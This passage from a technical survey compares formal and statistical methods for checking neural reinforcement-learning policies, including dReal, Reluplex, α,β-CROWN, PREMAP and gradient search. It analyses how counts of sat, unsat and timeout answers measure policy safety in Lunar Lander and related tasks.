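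Serrano and Warren acknowledge that strong compatibility fails, because every optimal policy for the original rewards takes the shortcut when nobody is watching. But here nobody wants to preserve the optimal policy. The penalty works because it changes the task by specifying which move the agent should avoid. The result is not evidence that an agent would behave well unsupervised in situations the queries don't describe.

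### Later training loops

No other group appears to have published a replication of Introspection Learning, but *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a later, similar method for deep reinforcement learning. The system first teaches the agent a safety property through reward shaping, which adds rewards or penalties during ordinary play. If the agent then hardly ever violates the property in play but a verifier shows that it still can, the system generates a few counterexamples and adds them to the buffer. This limits the artificial states to faults that ordinary play does not reveal, where a solver is most useful.

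dReal has had a larger role in control engineering, where a network has to satisfy a condition in every state of a region. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function. This is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system is stable. Training reduces the violations of these conditions at a set of sampled states, dReal then looks for a state that still violates them, and the state joins the samples. The loop ends when dReal returns unsat.

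Chang and colleagues add the states without labels. At each update, the training program recalculates how badly the current network violates the conditions at each sample. A false positive with no violation contributes nothing, so this loop doesn't need the check that Introspection Learning requires before it stores a fixed −100. The same kind of loop can train a safety certificate for a system without changing how the system acts. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* for systems whose equations are partly unknown, using a model built from one recorded trajectory.

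dReal is slow compared with a training step, and later loops call it less often. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, find most of their counterexamples with gradients:

1. Draw random states from the region.
2. Move each state repeatedly in the direction that makes the violation worse, keeping it inside the region.
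3. Add the resulting states to the training set.
4. Update the networks to reduce the violations over the whole set.
5. After several rounds, run dReal with δ = 0.001, and start again if any condition fails.

The paper describes dReal's counterexamples as training data too, but its printed algorithm adds only the states from the gradient search. In that version, dReal only determines when training may stop. The networks are small, with one layer of 8 to 32 tanh neurons and two to four state variables.

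On an inverted pendulum, their controller's average cost over 30 random starts was 37.8. A controller trained with a Lyapunov function under the same settings, and also verified by dReal, averaged 119.7. Both were trained on counterexamples, so the difference reflects the conditions the networks had to meet, not the value of the counterexamples. A third controller, optimised along sample trajectories without verification, averaged 38.8 on the pendulum. On an electrical circuit, its cost on sampled runs was lower than the verified controller's, at 15.0 against 19.5, even though it failed to stabilise the system.

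Other work goes further in replacing the solver during training. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reports that counterexamples from gradient search were enough to guide training, with the slower verifier run only once, at the end. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) also uses gradient search instead of SMT solvers to find counterexamples during training. Hu and colleagues keep dReal in the loop but call it only when faster searches find no more violations. These searches use gradients, a second network that generates candidates, and a swarm of points that share their best positions. Each state dReal finds is then one that the faster searches missed, so far fewer solver calls go to faults that were easy to find.

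A network trained on individual states, wherever they come from, can overfit to them and badly violate the required condition elsewhere. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) warns of this and offers an alternative that reduces the worst violation directly. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that it is unclear which states to add at each iteration, or how many. Introspection Learning has the same difficulty, because each query returns at most one state to represent an entire box.

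A penalty also doesn't show the agent what it should have done instead. Serrano and Warren suggested tracing the path that led to a violation to learn which earlier choices caused it. *VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) does something similar, but with decision trees instead of neural networks and without an SMT solver. Its verifier computes, step by step, which states the policy can reach. If some of these are unsafe, it traces them back to earlier states, going back ten steps in CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. Half of the new training episodes then start from those earlier states, where the agent can still recover, and the other half start normally so that it doesn't forget the rest of the task.

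König and colleagues ran the same loop without counterexamples as a control. When counterexamples were included, the average number of steps for which they could prove CartPole policies safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 out of 200, and the loop needed only two rounds to match ten rounds of the control. On a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, 53 of 60 runs turned an unsafe policy into one that provably reaches the goal from every starting position. The CartPole loop also accepts a retrained policy only if it can be proved safe for at least as many steps as the previous one. Introspection Learning has no such test, so later training can undo its corrections once the queries stop.

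## What do counts of sat, unsat and timeout say about a policy?

The queries that supply training states can also measure a policy. Serrano and Warren saved each agent's weights at intervals during training, ran the same queries on every saved network, and counted the answers. In their tables, sat means dReal returned a state in which the policy moves the craft away from the pad.

### The Lunar Lander counts

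Serrano and Warren compared 20 agents trained with introspection, which penalised the states the solver found, with 20 trained without it. They allowed the solver ten seconds per query, up from five during training. They used two selections of regions, a subset of those queried during training and an alternative selection for comparison.

| Regions | Agents | Unsat | Sat | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
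| Training selection | Baseline | 6.3% | 68.1% | 25.6% |
| Training selection | Introspection | 24.0% | 42.1% | 34.0% |
| Alternative selection | Baseline | 83.3% | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Alternative selection | Introspection | 85.3% | 0.6% | 14.2% |

The figures for the training selection are averages over four points in training. On these regions, introspection almost quadrupled the share of unsat answers and cut the share of sat answers by 26 percentage points.

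Every run's percentages are multiples of 1/24, which fits six queries at each of four checkpoints, or 480 answers per group of 20 runs. But in 33 of the 40 runs, the percentages are also multiples of 25%, which suggests that all six queries at a checkpoint usually had the same answer. Six such queries give little more information than one, so each group's sample size is better counted as 20 runs than as 480 answers.

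Both groups used the same random seeds, so we can compare them in pairs. Introspection produced more unsat answers in 11 pairs, fewer in 2 and the same number in 7. If introspection made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the 13 pairs that differ would occur about 2% of the time. The improvement on these regions is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The improvement was also measured on the same regions whose states Serrano and Warren penalized in training, so the counts mainly test whether the penalties worked there. The alternative selection comes closer to an independent test, although Serrano and Warren don't say whether it overlaps with the training queries. On that selection, the baseline agents had so few sat answers that introspection had little to correct. Serrano and Warren stress that the gain depends on the regions used in training and evaluation.

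### What the timeouts could hide

Sat fell by 26 points, while unsat rose by 17.7 and timeouts by 8.3. A bad state may still exist when dReal times out, so part of the fall in sat could come from faults that dReal no longer found within ten seconds.

Call a region bad if it contains at least one bad state, and suppose for now that every sat answer is genuine. The share of bad regions is then at least the sat share, and at most the sat and timeout shares together:

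- Baseline: between 68.1% and 93.8%.
- Introspection: between 42.1% and 76.0%.

These ranges overlap, so the counts alone don't prove that introspection reduced the number of bad regions. For the two groups to be equal, however, at least 77% of the introspection agents' timeouts would have to hide a bad state while none of the baseline's did. If the same fraction t of timeouts hides a bad state in both groups, the difference in percentage points is

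(68.1 + 25.6t) − (42.1 + 34.0t) = 26.0 − 8.4t,

which lies between about 17.7 and 26 whatever t is. Nothing guarantees that t is the same, but it would have to differ enormously for the advantage to disappear. For the alternative selection, the same assumption gives a difference of only one or two points.

Serrano and Warren could have narrowed these ranges with little computation by running a few thousand forward passes on random states in each region that timed out. Finding a bad state in a region would change its result from timeout to sat. A longer time limit or a faster computer would also resolve some timeouts, so the percentages depend on the time limit and hardware as well as the policy.

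Serrano and Warren also don't say whether they checked for false positives by running a forward pass on each state behind the sat counts, or how they classified a state that failed. The effect is probably small. If dReal returns a false positive from a region that also contains a real bad state, sat is still the right answer for that region. The count is wrong only if the bad action never has the highest output in the region but comes within dReal's tolerance of having it. The unsat counts are unaffected either way.

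### Unsat answers lost late in training

The introspection agents had more unsat answers early in training than at the end. An average over four checkpoints hides this decline, and anyone who deploys a policy cares mostly about the last checkpoint. Serrano and Warren suggest that the query schedule probably caused the decline, and that the agents forgot behaviour they had learned earlier. They also suspect that the final policies never reach the affected regions.

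The replay buffer may explain this. Training continues after the queries stop. The buffer holds 100,000 entries, and if it drops the oldest first, as such buffers usually do, the last penalised state is gone 100,000 steps after the final query. After that, the training data reflects the rule only through what the agent happens to experience.

Some of the lost unsat answers may not represent faults, because sensible braking also counts as bad in these queries. A better policy could therefore have more sat answers. Telling faults from sensible braking would require checking the velocities in the states the solver returned.

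The evidence for the decline is also limited. Serrano and Warren plot one run, number 480951, as a typical example, but their tables for the training selection show no unsat answers for that run in either group. The plot must therefore use other regions or checkpoints.

Keeping the penalised states in the buffer permanently would be a simple remedy, but it would not guarantee anything. *SafeAdapt* (2026) describes a stricter method, which computes a set of weight settings that all make the network avoid certain forbidden state-action pairs, then keeps later training within that set. Like Introspection Learning, it requires someone to specify the forbidden pairs but not to know how the environment behaves. It certifies the set with interval bounds, which loosen with each layer, so deeper networks have less room for further learning.

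### How much of a region is bad

A region counts as sat whether the policy misbehaves in one state or in all of them. In the two-action network, a single query over all x between −1 and 1 returns sat whether the policy takes A in 4% of the range (c = 1.522), 19% (c = 1.5) or 100% (c = 0.9).

The share of sat answers also depends on how finely one divides the region. With c = 1.5, one box gives 100% sat, four equal boxes give 50%, and ten give 20%. If Serrano and Warren's regions are all the same size, their counts imply that bad states fill at most 93.8% of the total volume for the baseline and at most 76.0% with introspection. The counts give no useful lower limit, because bad states might fill only a tiny part of each sat region.

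A more informative measure is the violation rate, the fraction of a region's volume in which the policy takes the bad action. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) introduced it for policies, and Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, showed how to compute it with any solver that gives exact answers:

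1. Ask whether the region contains a bad state. If the answer is unsat, its violation rate is 0.
2. Otherwise, ask whether it contains a good state. If the answer is unsat, its violation rate is 1.
3. Otherwise, split the region in half and repeat for each part.

On the interval from 0 to 1 with c = 1.5, four rounds of halving show that the policy takes A everywhere up to 0.1875 and nowhere beyond 0.25. The violation rate is therefore between 18.75% and 25%, and further halving narrows the range. At its default tolerance, dReal isn't guaranteed to return unsat for either question between about 0.187 and 0.195, so the narrowest range it can guarantee is about 18.7% to 19.5%. The procedure classifies a box using only unsat answers, so false positives cannot make these bounds wrong.

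Exact counting takes much longer as the number of network inputs grows. Marzari and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the same size as the Lunar Lander policy but with ReLU. The exact count took between three and four hours with two inputs and didn't finish in 24 hours with five. They prove that exact counting is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a Boolean formula.

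Their faster method estimates the rate by following one random path through the splits. It samples some bad states, splits the region at their median along one variable, and keeps one side at random. After s splits, when the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, the estimate is

2^(s−β) × (bad volume in the piece) / (volume of the whole region).

Each bad state remains after s random choices with probability 2^(−s), so the estimate averages 2^(−β) times the true rate. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can exceed its average by a given factor, implies that the estimate is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02, repeat the process 350 times and keep the smallest estimate. It is too high only if all 350 are, which has probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%, so it is almost certainly a lower bound. Running the method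 on the good states gives an upper bound on the rate of bad states.

With five inputs, this took about two hours and left a range four or five percentage points wide. That is too wide for choosing the safest of several networks, which is one of the uses they propose. They report ranges for five ACAS Xu networks that all break the same rule. Every range includes all values from 2.35% to 3.43%, so the ranges can't be used to rank the networks.

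If an estimate without a proof is enough, running the policy on random states takes far less computation than using a solver. With 10,000 uniformly drawn states, the standard error of the estimated share is at most half a percentage point, however many inputs the network has. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) samples states around the agent's current one during training and uses the share of bad decisions as a cost, because formal tools are too slow for this.

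Samples that include no bad state can still put an upper bound on the violation rate, at a chosen confidence. If the rate is p, then n random samples all miss the bad states with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) applies this to boxes that should contain only one kind of state. For 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box is of that kind, the formula requires 1,379 samples, all of that kind. Faults can be much rarer than the remaining 0.5%. One of the CartPole decision trees that König and colleagues examined failed from 12 of 100 million random starting states.

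The 2020 paper warns that the violation rate is also not the probability that the policy misbehaves in use. The rate gives every state in the region equal weight, but the agent may visit some constantly and others never. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a safe output when the inputs follow a given distribution. For a policy, someone would first have to estimate how often it visits each state, and this distribution would change whenever training changed the policy.

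### Separating the proved part from the rest

Another approach is to record which regions of the input space return unsat. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses these regions to decide when a policy needs a shield, a separate program that checks each action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Shielding prevents violations but slows every decision, so the method switches the shield off wherever a solver has proved the policy safe.

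Their experiments also show that a single sat answer does little to distinguish one policy from another. They trained more than 250 agents to steer a particle past obstacles and examined the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but the solver found a state in which each one would collide. In a separate measurement without a shield, the five agents' collision rates ranged from 0.21% to 0.62%.

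To build the map, a sampling program splits the input space into boxes and provisionally labels a box safe if it finds no bad state there. Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, then checks each of these boxes and relabels it unsafe if it finds a counterexample. This took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy. The process left about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, so a clustering step merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged boxes can include some safe states, which makes the shield run more often than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. Marabou supports only some activation functions. For a tanh policy, dReal could check the boxes instead, and any box that returned a timeout or δ-sat would go in the shielded part.

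The map can be used to measure what share of its steps the agent spends outside the proved part when it runs. For the five particle policies, this share was between 29% and 45%. Restricting the shield to those steps reduced the running time from 31–40 times that of the unshielded policy to 13–22 times. For five robot navigation policies, the share ranged from 1.3% to 61.7%, but Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou check for these policies, so their safe regions are based only on sampling.

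A large unproved share doesn't necessarily mean many bad actions. One particle policy spent 32% of its steps outside the proved part, and an always-on shield changed 5.6% of its actions. Another spent 29% of its steps there, but the shield changed 9.6% of its actions.

Two measures from 2026 assess behaviour over time instead of single actions. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) enlarge a robot controller's operating region during training and test it statistically. They propose the size of the final region as an indicator of the controller's quality. König and colleagues divide the starting positions in the continuous version of Mountain Car into 16,384 equal intervals and report the share from which the car provably reaches the goal within 200 steps. This share averaged 55.7% before their retraining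 and 99.6% after it.

König and colleagues also checked the intervals without a proof and found an actual failed run in 98.6% of them. The proved share therefore understates the true share by at most 1.8 points. Serrano and Warren's timeouts leave a gap of 26 to 34 points. In CartPole, where the verifier often ran out of memory, König and colleagues treated the number of steps proved so far as a lower bound and didn't rank two policies if both had only lower bounds. By the end of retraining, 32 of the 48 pairs were equal or impossible to rank.

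## Which other methods find such states, and when do they do better?

For a ReLU policy, a solver built for piecewise-linear networks should do better than dReal. For a tanh policy with more than a few inputs, methods that bound the network with linear functions probably will too. dReal remains useful for small problems and for formulas that combine the policy with other non-linear functions. The methods differ in which networks they work on, whether they can prove that no such state exists, and how large a network they have been used on.

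### Solvers for piecewise-linear networks

Each ReLU neuron has two linear cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that delays the choice between them for as long as possible, instead of answering a query the obvious way, by trying every combination of cases.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. Simplex gives every variable a value and keeps all the linear equations true. If a variable is outside its bounds, simplex moves it back and adjusts others to compensate, repeating this until every variable is within bounds or no adjustment can fix a violation. Reluplex gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It repairs a pair by changing one of the values. It splits the query into two cases, one with the neuron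 active and one with its output at 0, only after repairing the same pair five times.

A small example from the paper needs no splits. The input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. The query is whether the output can be at least 0.5.

1. Every value starts at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output has to equal the sum of the two neurons, so the first neuron's output rises to 0.5.
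3. That neuron's weighted sum is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so it rises to 0.5 as well.
4. The weighted sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5 and the second neuron's weighted sum becomes −0.5.
5. ReLU(−0.5) is 0, which is already the second neuron's output. Every condition holds, and the solver returns x = 0.5.

Reluplex also tightens the bounds on each variable during the search. If the bounds show that a neuron's weighted sum cannot be negative, the neuron is always active and doesn't need a split. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active. In a network with 300 neurons, that leaves up to 2³⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons instead of 2³⁰⁰.

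Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The first test used eight simple queries about whether one score could reach a given value, with a limit of four hours each. The general SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their slow exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLU. The test did not include dReal.

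Queries about actions took longer. Reluplex proved that, in the region tested, none of 42 networks advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, taking an average of 11 minutes per network. It took 11 hours to find a state in which one network breaks a different rule, and a query about strong turns timed out.

These proofs are weaker than dReal's in one respect, because Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It measures the accumulated rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee a correct answer. The spurious actions that Julian and Kochenderfer found came from a similar tolerance at the edges of a region.

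Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also accepts piecewise-linear functions other than ReLU and can split a query into parts and solve them in parallel. Another approach is to give each undecided ReLU a 0-or-1 variable and pass the problem to an optimiser such as Gurobi.

### Can a piecewise-linear function replace tanh?

None of these solvers can represent tanh exactly, but they can represent HardTanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. Z3 can also handle HardTanh, because each neuron has three linear cases.

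HardTanh has roughly the same shape as tanh, but replacing tanh with it in a trained policy can reverse the answer to a query. In the two-action network, A's score would become 2 − |x|. With c = 1.6, the HardTanh policy takes A for every x within 0.4 of zero, while the tanh policy never takes A. Anyone who wants to use a piecewise-linear solver should therefore train the policy with HardTanh or ReLU from the start.

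The original version of Aurora, a policy that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network, uses tanh, which many verifiers do not accept. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks a retrained ReLU version that performs about as well. The results apply to that version and may not hold for the original.

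### Bound propagation

Interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent, which is a major reason dReal has to examine so many boxes. Bound propagation encloses each neuron between two straight lines, which preserves much of the neurons' shared dependence on the inputs.

The two-action network shows how much this can help. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's weighted sum x + 1 lies between 0 and 2. Tanh bends downwards there, so every tangent lies on or above the curve. The tangent at the middle of the range gives

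tanh(x + 1) ≤ 0.7616 + 0.42x.

By symmetry, the second neuron gives

−tanh(x − 1) ≤ 0.7616 − 0.42x.

When we add the two lines, the terms in x cancel, so A's score is at most 1.5232 for every x in the range. This proves unsat for c = 1.5236 in one step, whereas evaluating and halving boxes took 215 steps. The example is unusually favourable because A's score happens to peak where both tangents touch their curves.

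If a neuron's range includes both negative and positive numbers, tanh bends upwards below zero and downwards above it, so a tangent may cut through the curve. The upper line then usually starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again further right. These lines are looser, but splitting the range at zero gives two pieces that each bend only one way. Lines can bound sine in the same way.

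For a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through zero with any slope α between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts α to make the final bound as tight as possible. This is the α in α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won the annual competition for such tools from 2021 to 2023. The β stands for a second set of adjustable numbers, which account for neurons the program has already split into cases.

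With several layers, the program works backwards from the action's lead over another action. It replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight, until only a linear function of the state remains. It then finds the function's largest value on the box by setting every input with a positive coefficient to its upper end and the rest to their lower ends. If that value is negative, the policy never takes the action in the box. Otherwise, the program splits the box or one of the neurons and tries again. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many boxes in parallel.

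*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports times for α,β-CROWN on a CartPole policy with two layers of 64 ReLU neurons. α,β-CROWN took 3.3 seconds to prove that the policy always meets the action constraint in a narrow region, and 6.9 seconds to show that it does not always meet it in a wider one. On an image classifier with 600 hidden neurons, it stopped without an answer after 267 seconds, so bound propagation can also time out.

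### How much faster is it than dReal?

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (2025), a control engineering paper, trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function, as Chang and colleagues did. It extends α,β-CROWN to check the stability conditions and reports that this is 40 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal.

These were stability checks rather than queries about which action a policy takes. A stability condition multiplies the slope of one network by the motion of the system, so its formula is more complicated than an action constraint. The same method should still do better on action queries, because interval arithmetic overestimates the same kinds of sums in both, but the size of the gain may differ. Some of the gain may also come from hardware, since dReal does not use a graphics processor.

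Zangooei and colleagues compared Marabou, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN on trained policies, but did not include dReal. A fair comparison of dReal and α,β-CROWN would run both on the same tanh policy and regions, with the same time limit.

### Gradient search

Gradient search is often the fastest way to find a bad state if one exists, and several of the training loops use it to find counterexamples. For a policy, it starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the action's lead, succeeding when the lead reaches zero.

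Computing a gradient takes roughly as long as three forward passes. For the Lunar Lander policy, 10,000 random starts with 50 steps each would need about two billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a few seconds. Gradient search works on networks far too large for any solver in this section, and with any activation function that has a usable slope.

It can also find states that plain sampling misses, such as those in the earlier example, where the bad region spans a twentieth of the range of each of six variables. If the lead rises towards that region from anywhere within half the range of each variable, one random start in 64 will reach it, or about 156 of the 10,000 starts.

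The search can stop at a low peak, and it can also stall where the network's output is almost flat. When a tanh neuron's weighted sum is 5, its slope is only 0.00018, so a change in the input barely affects its output. An inactive ReLU neuron has a slope of exactly zero. Using more starting points reduces both problems, but a failed search still doesn't prove that no such state exists.

If a forward pass confirms that the policy takes the specified action in a state, that state is a valid example whether gradient search or a solver found it. When the only aim is to collect training examples, as in Introspection Learning, it makes sense to run gradient search first and use a solver only for the regions where that search fails.

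### Symbolic interpolation

Some methods describe the whole set of states that lead to an action, called the preimage of that action, rather than returning one state or one small box. For a ReLU network, the exact preimage is a collection of polytopes, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an exact method took 53 minutes for a network with two inputs and 20 neurons.

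Approximate methods compute an inner set, an outer set or both. The inner set contains only states that lead to the action, so any state in it is a solution to the query. The outer set contains every such state and perhaps some others, so if it is empty, the query is unsatisfiable.

Dathathri, Gao and Murray, in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, build the outer set by working backwards one layer at a time. (Gao also led the work behind dReal.) For a CartPole policy that pushes left or right, the procedure for "left" is roughly this:

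1. Sample states in which the policy pushes right, and record the values at every layer.
2. At the last layer, find a few linear inequalities that hold for all values that lead to "left" but exclude the recorded values.
3. Use these inequalities as the condition that the layer before has to meet, and repeat until the inequalities are about the state itself.

Logicians call the formula in step 2 an interpolant. It contains one set, excludes another, and uses only the variables common to both. The samples keep the outer set from becoming too loose, but the guarantee does not depend on them. At every layer, a verifier checks that the inequalities include everything they should, and any counterexample forces a revision.

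Each check involves one layer instead of the whole network, so the running time grew almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. The largest networks in the scaling test by Dathathri and colleagues had only two inputs and four hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The method also requires a piecewise-linear network.

The outer sets can be very simple. On CartPole, each took less than five minutes to compute and consisted of two linear inequalities joined by "or". Dathathri and colleagues then replaced the network with a controller that used only the inequalities for "left", and the average score stayed at a perfect 200. The outer set may contain states in which the network would push right, so the two controllers can still act differently, but any such differences did not affect the score.

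They also computed an outer set for a swimming robot with eight inputs, covering the states in which its two joints apply a large total torque. The set was meant for a monitor that reads noisy sensors and raises an alarm if any true state close to the reading could produce a large torque. Using the simplified set instead of the network, Z3 took 0.14 seconds on average to check a reading. An outer set can also include states that don't produce a large torque, so the monitor may raise false alarms, but it should not miss a dangerous state.

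Dathathri and colleagues recommend a direct verifier instead when someone has only a few simple properties to check, because describing a whole set is harder than finding one member of it.

### Preimage approximation

The linear bounds from bound propagation can describe the set more quickly. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) uses the lower bound for the inner set, and *PREMAP* adds the upper bound for the outer set.

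Take the two-action network with c = 1.5 and the box from 0 to 0.25. Both neurons bend in a single direction there, so the straight lines between the ends of their curves bound A's lead from below:

lead ≥ 0.0232 − 0.159x.

The right side is positive up to x = 0.146, so the policy always takes A there. The upper line, from tangents at the middle of the box, reaches zero at 0.208, so the policy never takes A between there and 0.25. The true boundary is 0.191, so the inner set covers about 76% of the states in the box that lead to A. Splitting the box at 0.125 raises the coverage to 95%, because the inner set then includes all of the first half and reaches 0.180 in the second.

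With more inputs, each comparison between two scores gives one linear inequality, and together these inequalities define a polytope inside the box. The program uses samples to estimate which box is missing the most volume, then splits it along the input that should improve the result most. Bad estimates can slow the program down but cannot put a wrong state into the inner set. The user can stop the program at any time and keep the polytopes found so far.

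Zhang and colleagues ran both versions on Lunar Lander for the action "fire main engine". Their policy has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, twice as wide as Serrano and Warren's tanh network. In the input region, the craft is left of the pad's centre, moving right and descending. They increased the range of descent speeds in three steps and aimed for an inner set that covers 75% of the preimage. For the narrowest range, *PREMAP* reached this target in 14 seconds with 18 polytopes. For the widest, it took 76 seconds and 97 polytopes, while the 2023 version took 135 seconds. An outer set with at most 1.25 times the volume of the preimage took 2 to 72 seconds.

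These times are encouraging for a network with eight inputs, but we can learn little from the sets about how the policy flies, because the region is odd. It keeps both leg-contact flags between 0.9 and 1 while the height ranges from 0 to 1, so most of its states describe a craft high above the pad with both legs on the ground.

A second Lunar Lander test is closer to a safety requirement. When the craft is descending rapidly, at a vertical velocity between −2 and −1, it should fire the main engine to avoid a hard landing. Zhang and colleagues proved in 429 seconds that the policy does so in at least 90% of the region by volume. For this proof, the program computes the polytopes' volume exactly instead of estimating it from samples. The exact count by Marzari and colleagues did not finish in 24 hours for a smaller network with five inputs. A lower bound of 90% is easier to prove than an exact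 count, and is often enough for engineering purposes.

The other 10% may contain states where the policy takes the wrong action, states the program has not yet resolved, or both. To find a wrong action, one could run the same method for each of the other three engine commands, or sample from the part the polytopes don't cover.

The method takes longer on larger networks and on conditions that involve more outputs. For a 512-neuron policy that steers an aircraft alongside another, covering 75% of the widest region took 590 seconds and 677 polytopes. All the tested policies use ReLU. The papers say the method extends to other activation functions that lines can bound, such as tanh, but they do not report how well it works on them.

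### Queries that do not name a bad action

All the queries so far require someone to decide in advance which action is wrong. Zangooei and colleagues object that earlier checks of policies for computer systems also require someone to choose a concrete state. Each check starts from that state and the action expected there, and examines only a small neighbourhood around it, so it covers very little of the state space. In reinforcement learning there is also no list of correct actions to show which states are worth checking.

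Only part of this criticism applies to Serrano and Warren. Their queries cover whole regions, but they still had to specify which actions are wrong.

The alternative is to compare the policy with itself. The formula contains two copies of the neural network, one with input x and the other with input x + s, where s is a small change. The solver searches for values of x and s at which the two copies take actions that differ too much or in the wrong direction. For example, Pensieve, a policy that picks one of six bitrates for streaming video, should not drop the bitrate by three levels or more when the measured network speed rises slightly.

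The program diffRL writes a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. Each query requires action i to have the highest score in the first copy and action j in the second. Existing solvers can handle these queries, and the property fails exactly when at least one of them has a solution. The bitrate rule needs six queries. A similar rule for CMARS, a policy that divides radio capacity among groups of users, needs 105 when there are 30 possible allocations.

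One state found for CMARS would be hard to anticipate, because it occurs in a lightly loaded network, where changing the inputs by at most 0.001 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29. Finding it did not require anyone to guess beforehand that either allocation was wrong.

No solver was best on every policy. When the policy had two layers of 32 neurons, only Gurobi finished all the CMARS queries within ten minutes each. When the policy had a third layer and 15 actions, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi. α,β-CROWN finished every query for the three-layer policy with 30 actions, but it found fewer violations than Marabou on most of the CMARS policies. For the larger version of Pensieve, about 60% of the answered queries were answered by only one of the two solvers used.

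The size of the policy mattered too. Reducing the width of Pensieve's layers from 128 to 64 cut the number of unanswered queries by about 45%, while the rewards during training were nearly identical. Training a smaller policy is therefore worth trying before verification, whether with dReal or another tool.

This kind of property suits actions with a natural order, such as bitrates. In Lunar Lander, the policy has to switch between engines, so a rule against any switch after a small change would fail at every boundary between actions. One could forbid only a direct switch from the left engine to the right, but a good pilot might make that switch. The second copy also doubles the number of neurons, and s adds more variables, so dReal would probably have difficulty solving such a query for an eight-input policy.

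### When dReal is still the better choice

The table lists a large example for each method, taken from the tests described here and in earlier sections.

| Method | Networks | Can it prove that no state exists? | Large example |
|---|---|---|---|
| dReal | tanh and many other non-linear functions | yes | 64 neurons, 8 inputs |
| Reluplex | ReLU | yes, apart from rounding | 300 neurons, 5 inputs |
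| α,β-CROWN | functions that lines can bound | yes, apart from rounding | about 103,000 weights and biases, 25 inputs |
| Gradient search | any with usable slopes | no | no fixed limit |
| Symbolic interpolation | piecewise-linear | yes | 80 neurons, 2 inputs |
| PREMAP | ReLU in the tests | yes, apart from rounding | 512 neurons, 8 inputs |

For a network with two or three inputs and a few dozen neurons, dReal may answer in a fraction of a second, as it did for Peruffo and colleagues, so a faster verifier would save almost no time. dReal also rounds its intervals outwards, so its unsat answers do not depend on rounding errors being small.

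dReal's other advantage is that the user can write almost any condition directly into the formula. In Lunar Lander, for example, the main engine's sideways push depends on the sine of the tilt angle, so a query for states in which the policy fires the main engine and the push carries the craft away from the pad must include a sine as well as the network. In dReal, the user adds one line for this. A solver for piecewise-linear networks would have to approximate the sine, and with a bound-propagation tool the user must write the sine and any products as extra layers of the network.

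Dathathri and colleagues combined the two approaches on CartPole. They replaced the network with the few linear inequalities from interpolation, then gave dReal those inequalities and the equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines. dReal proved in 0.124 seconds that the pole's angular speed cannot exceed 0.5 after one step if every variable starts within 0.1 of zero. When they lowered the limit to 0.3, dReal took 0.037 seconds to find a starting state that leads to a speed of 0.31. dReal was fast partly because the formula no longer contained any neurons.

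This advantage seems to last only while the problem is small, since α,β-CROWN can also handle equations of motion and was much faster in the 2025 stability checks. For a tanh policy with eight inputs, a sensible order is gradient search first, followed by bound propagation on the regions where the search finds nothing. dReal can then check the small boxes that remain, or handle queries with conditions that the other tools do not accept.

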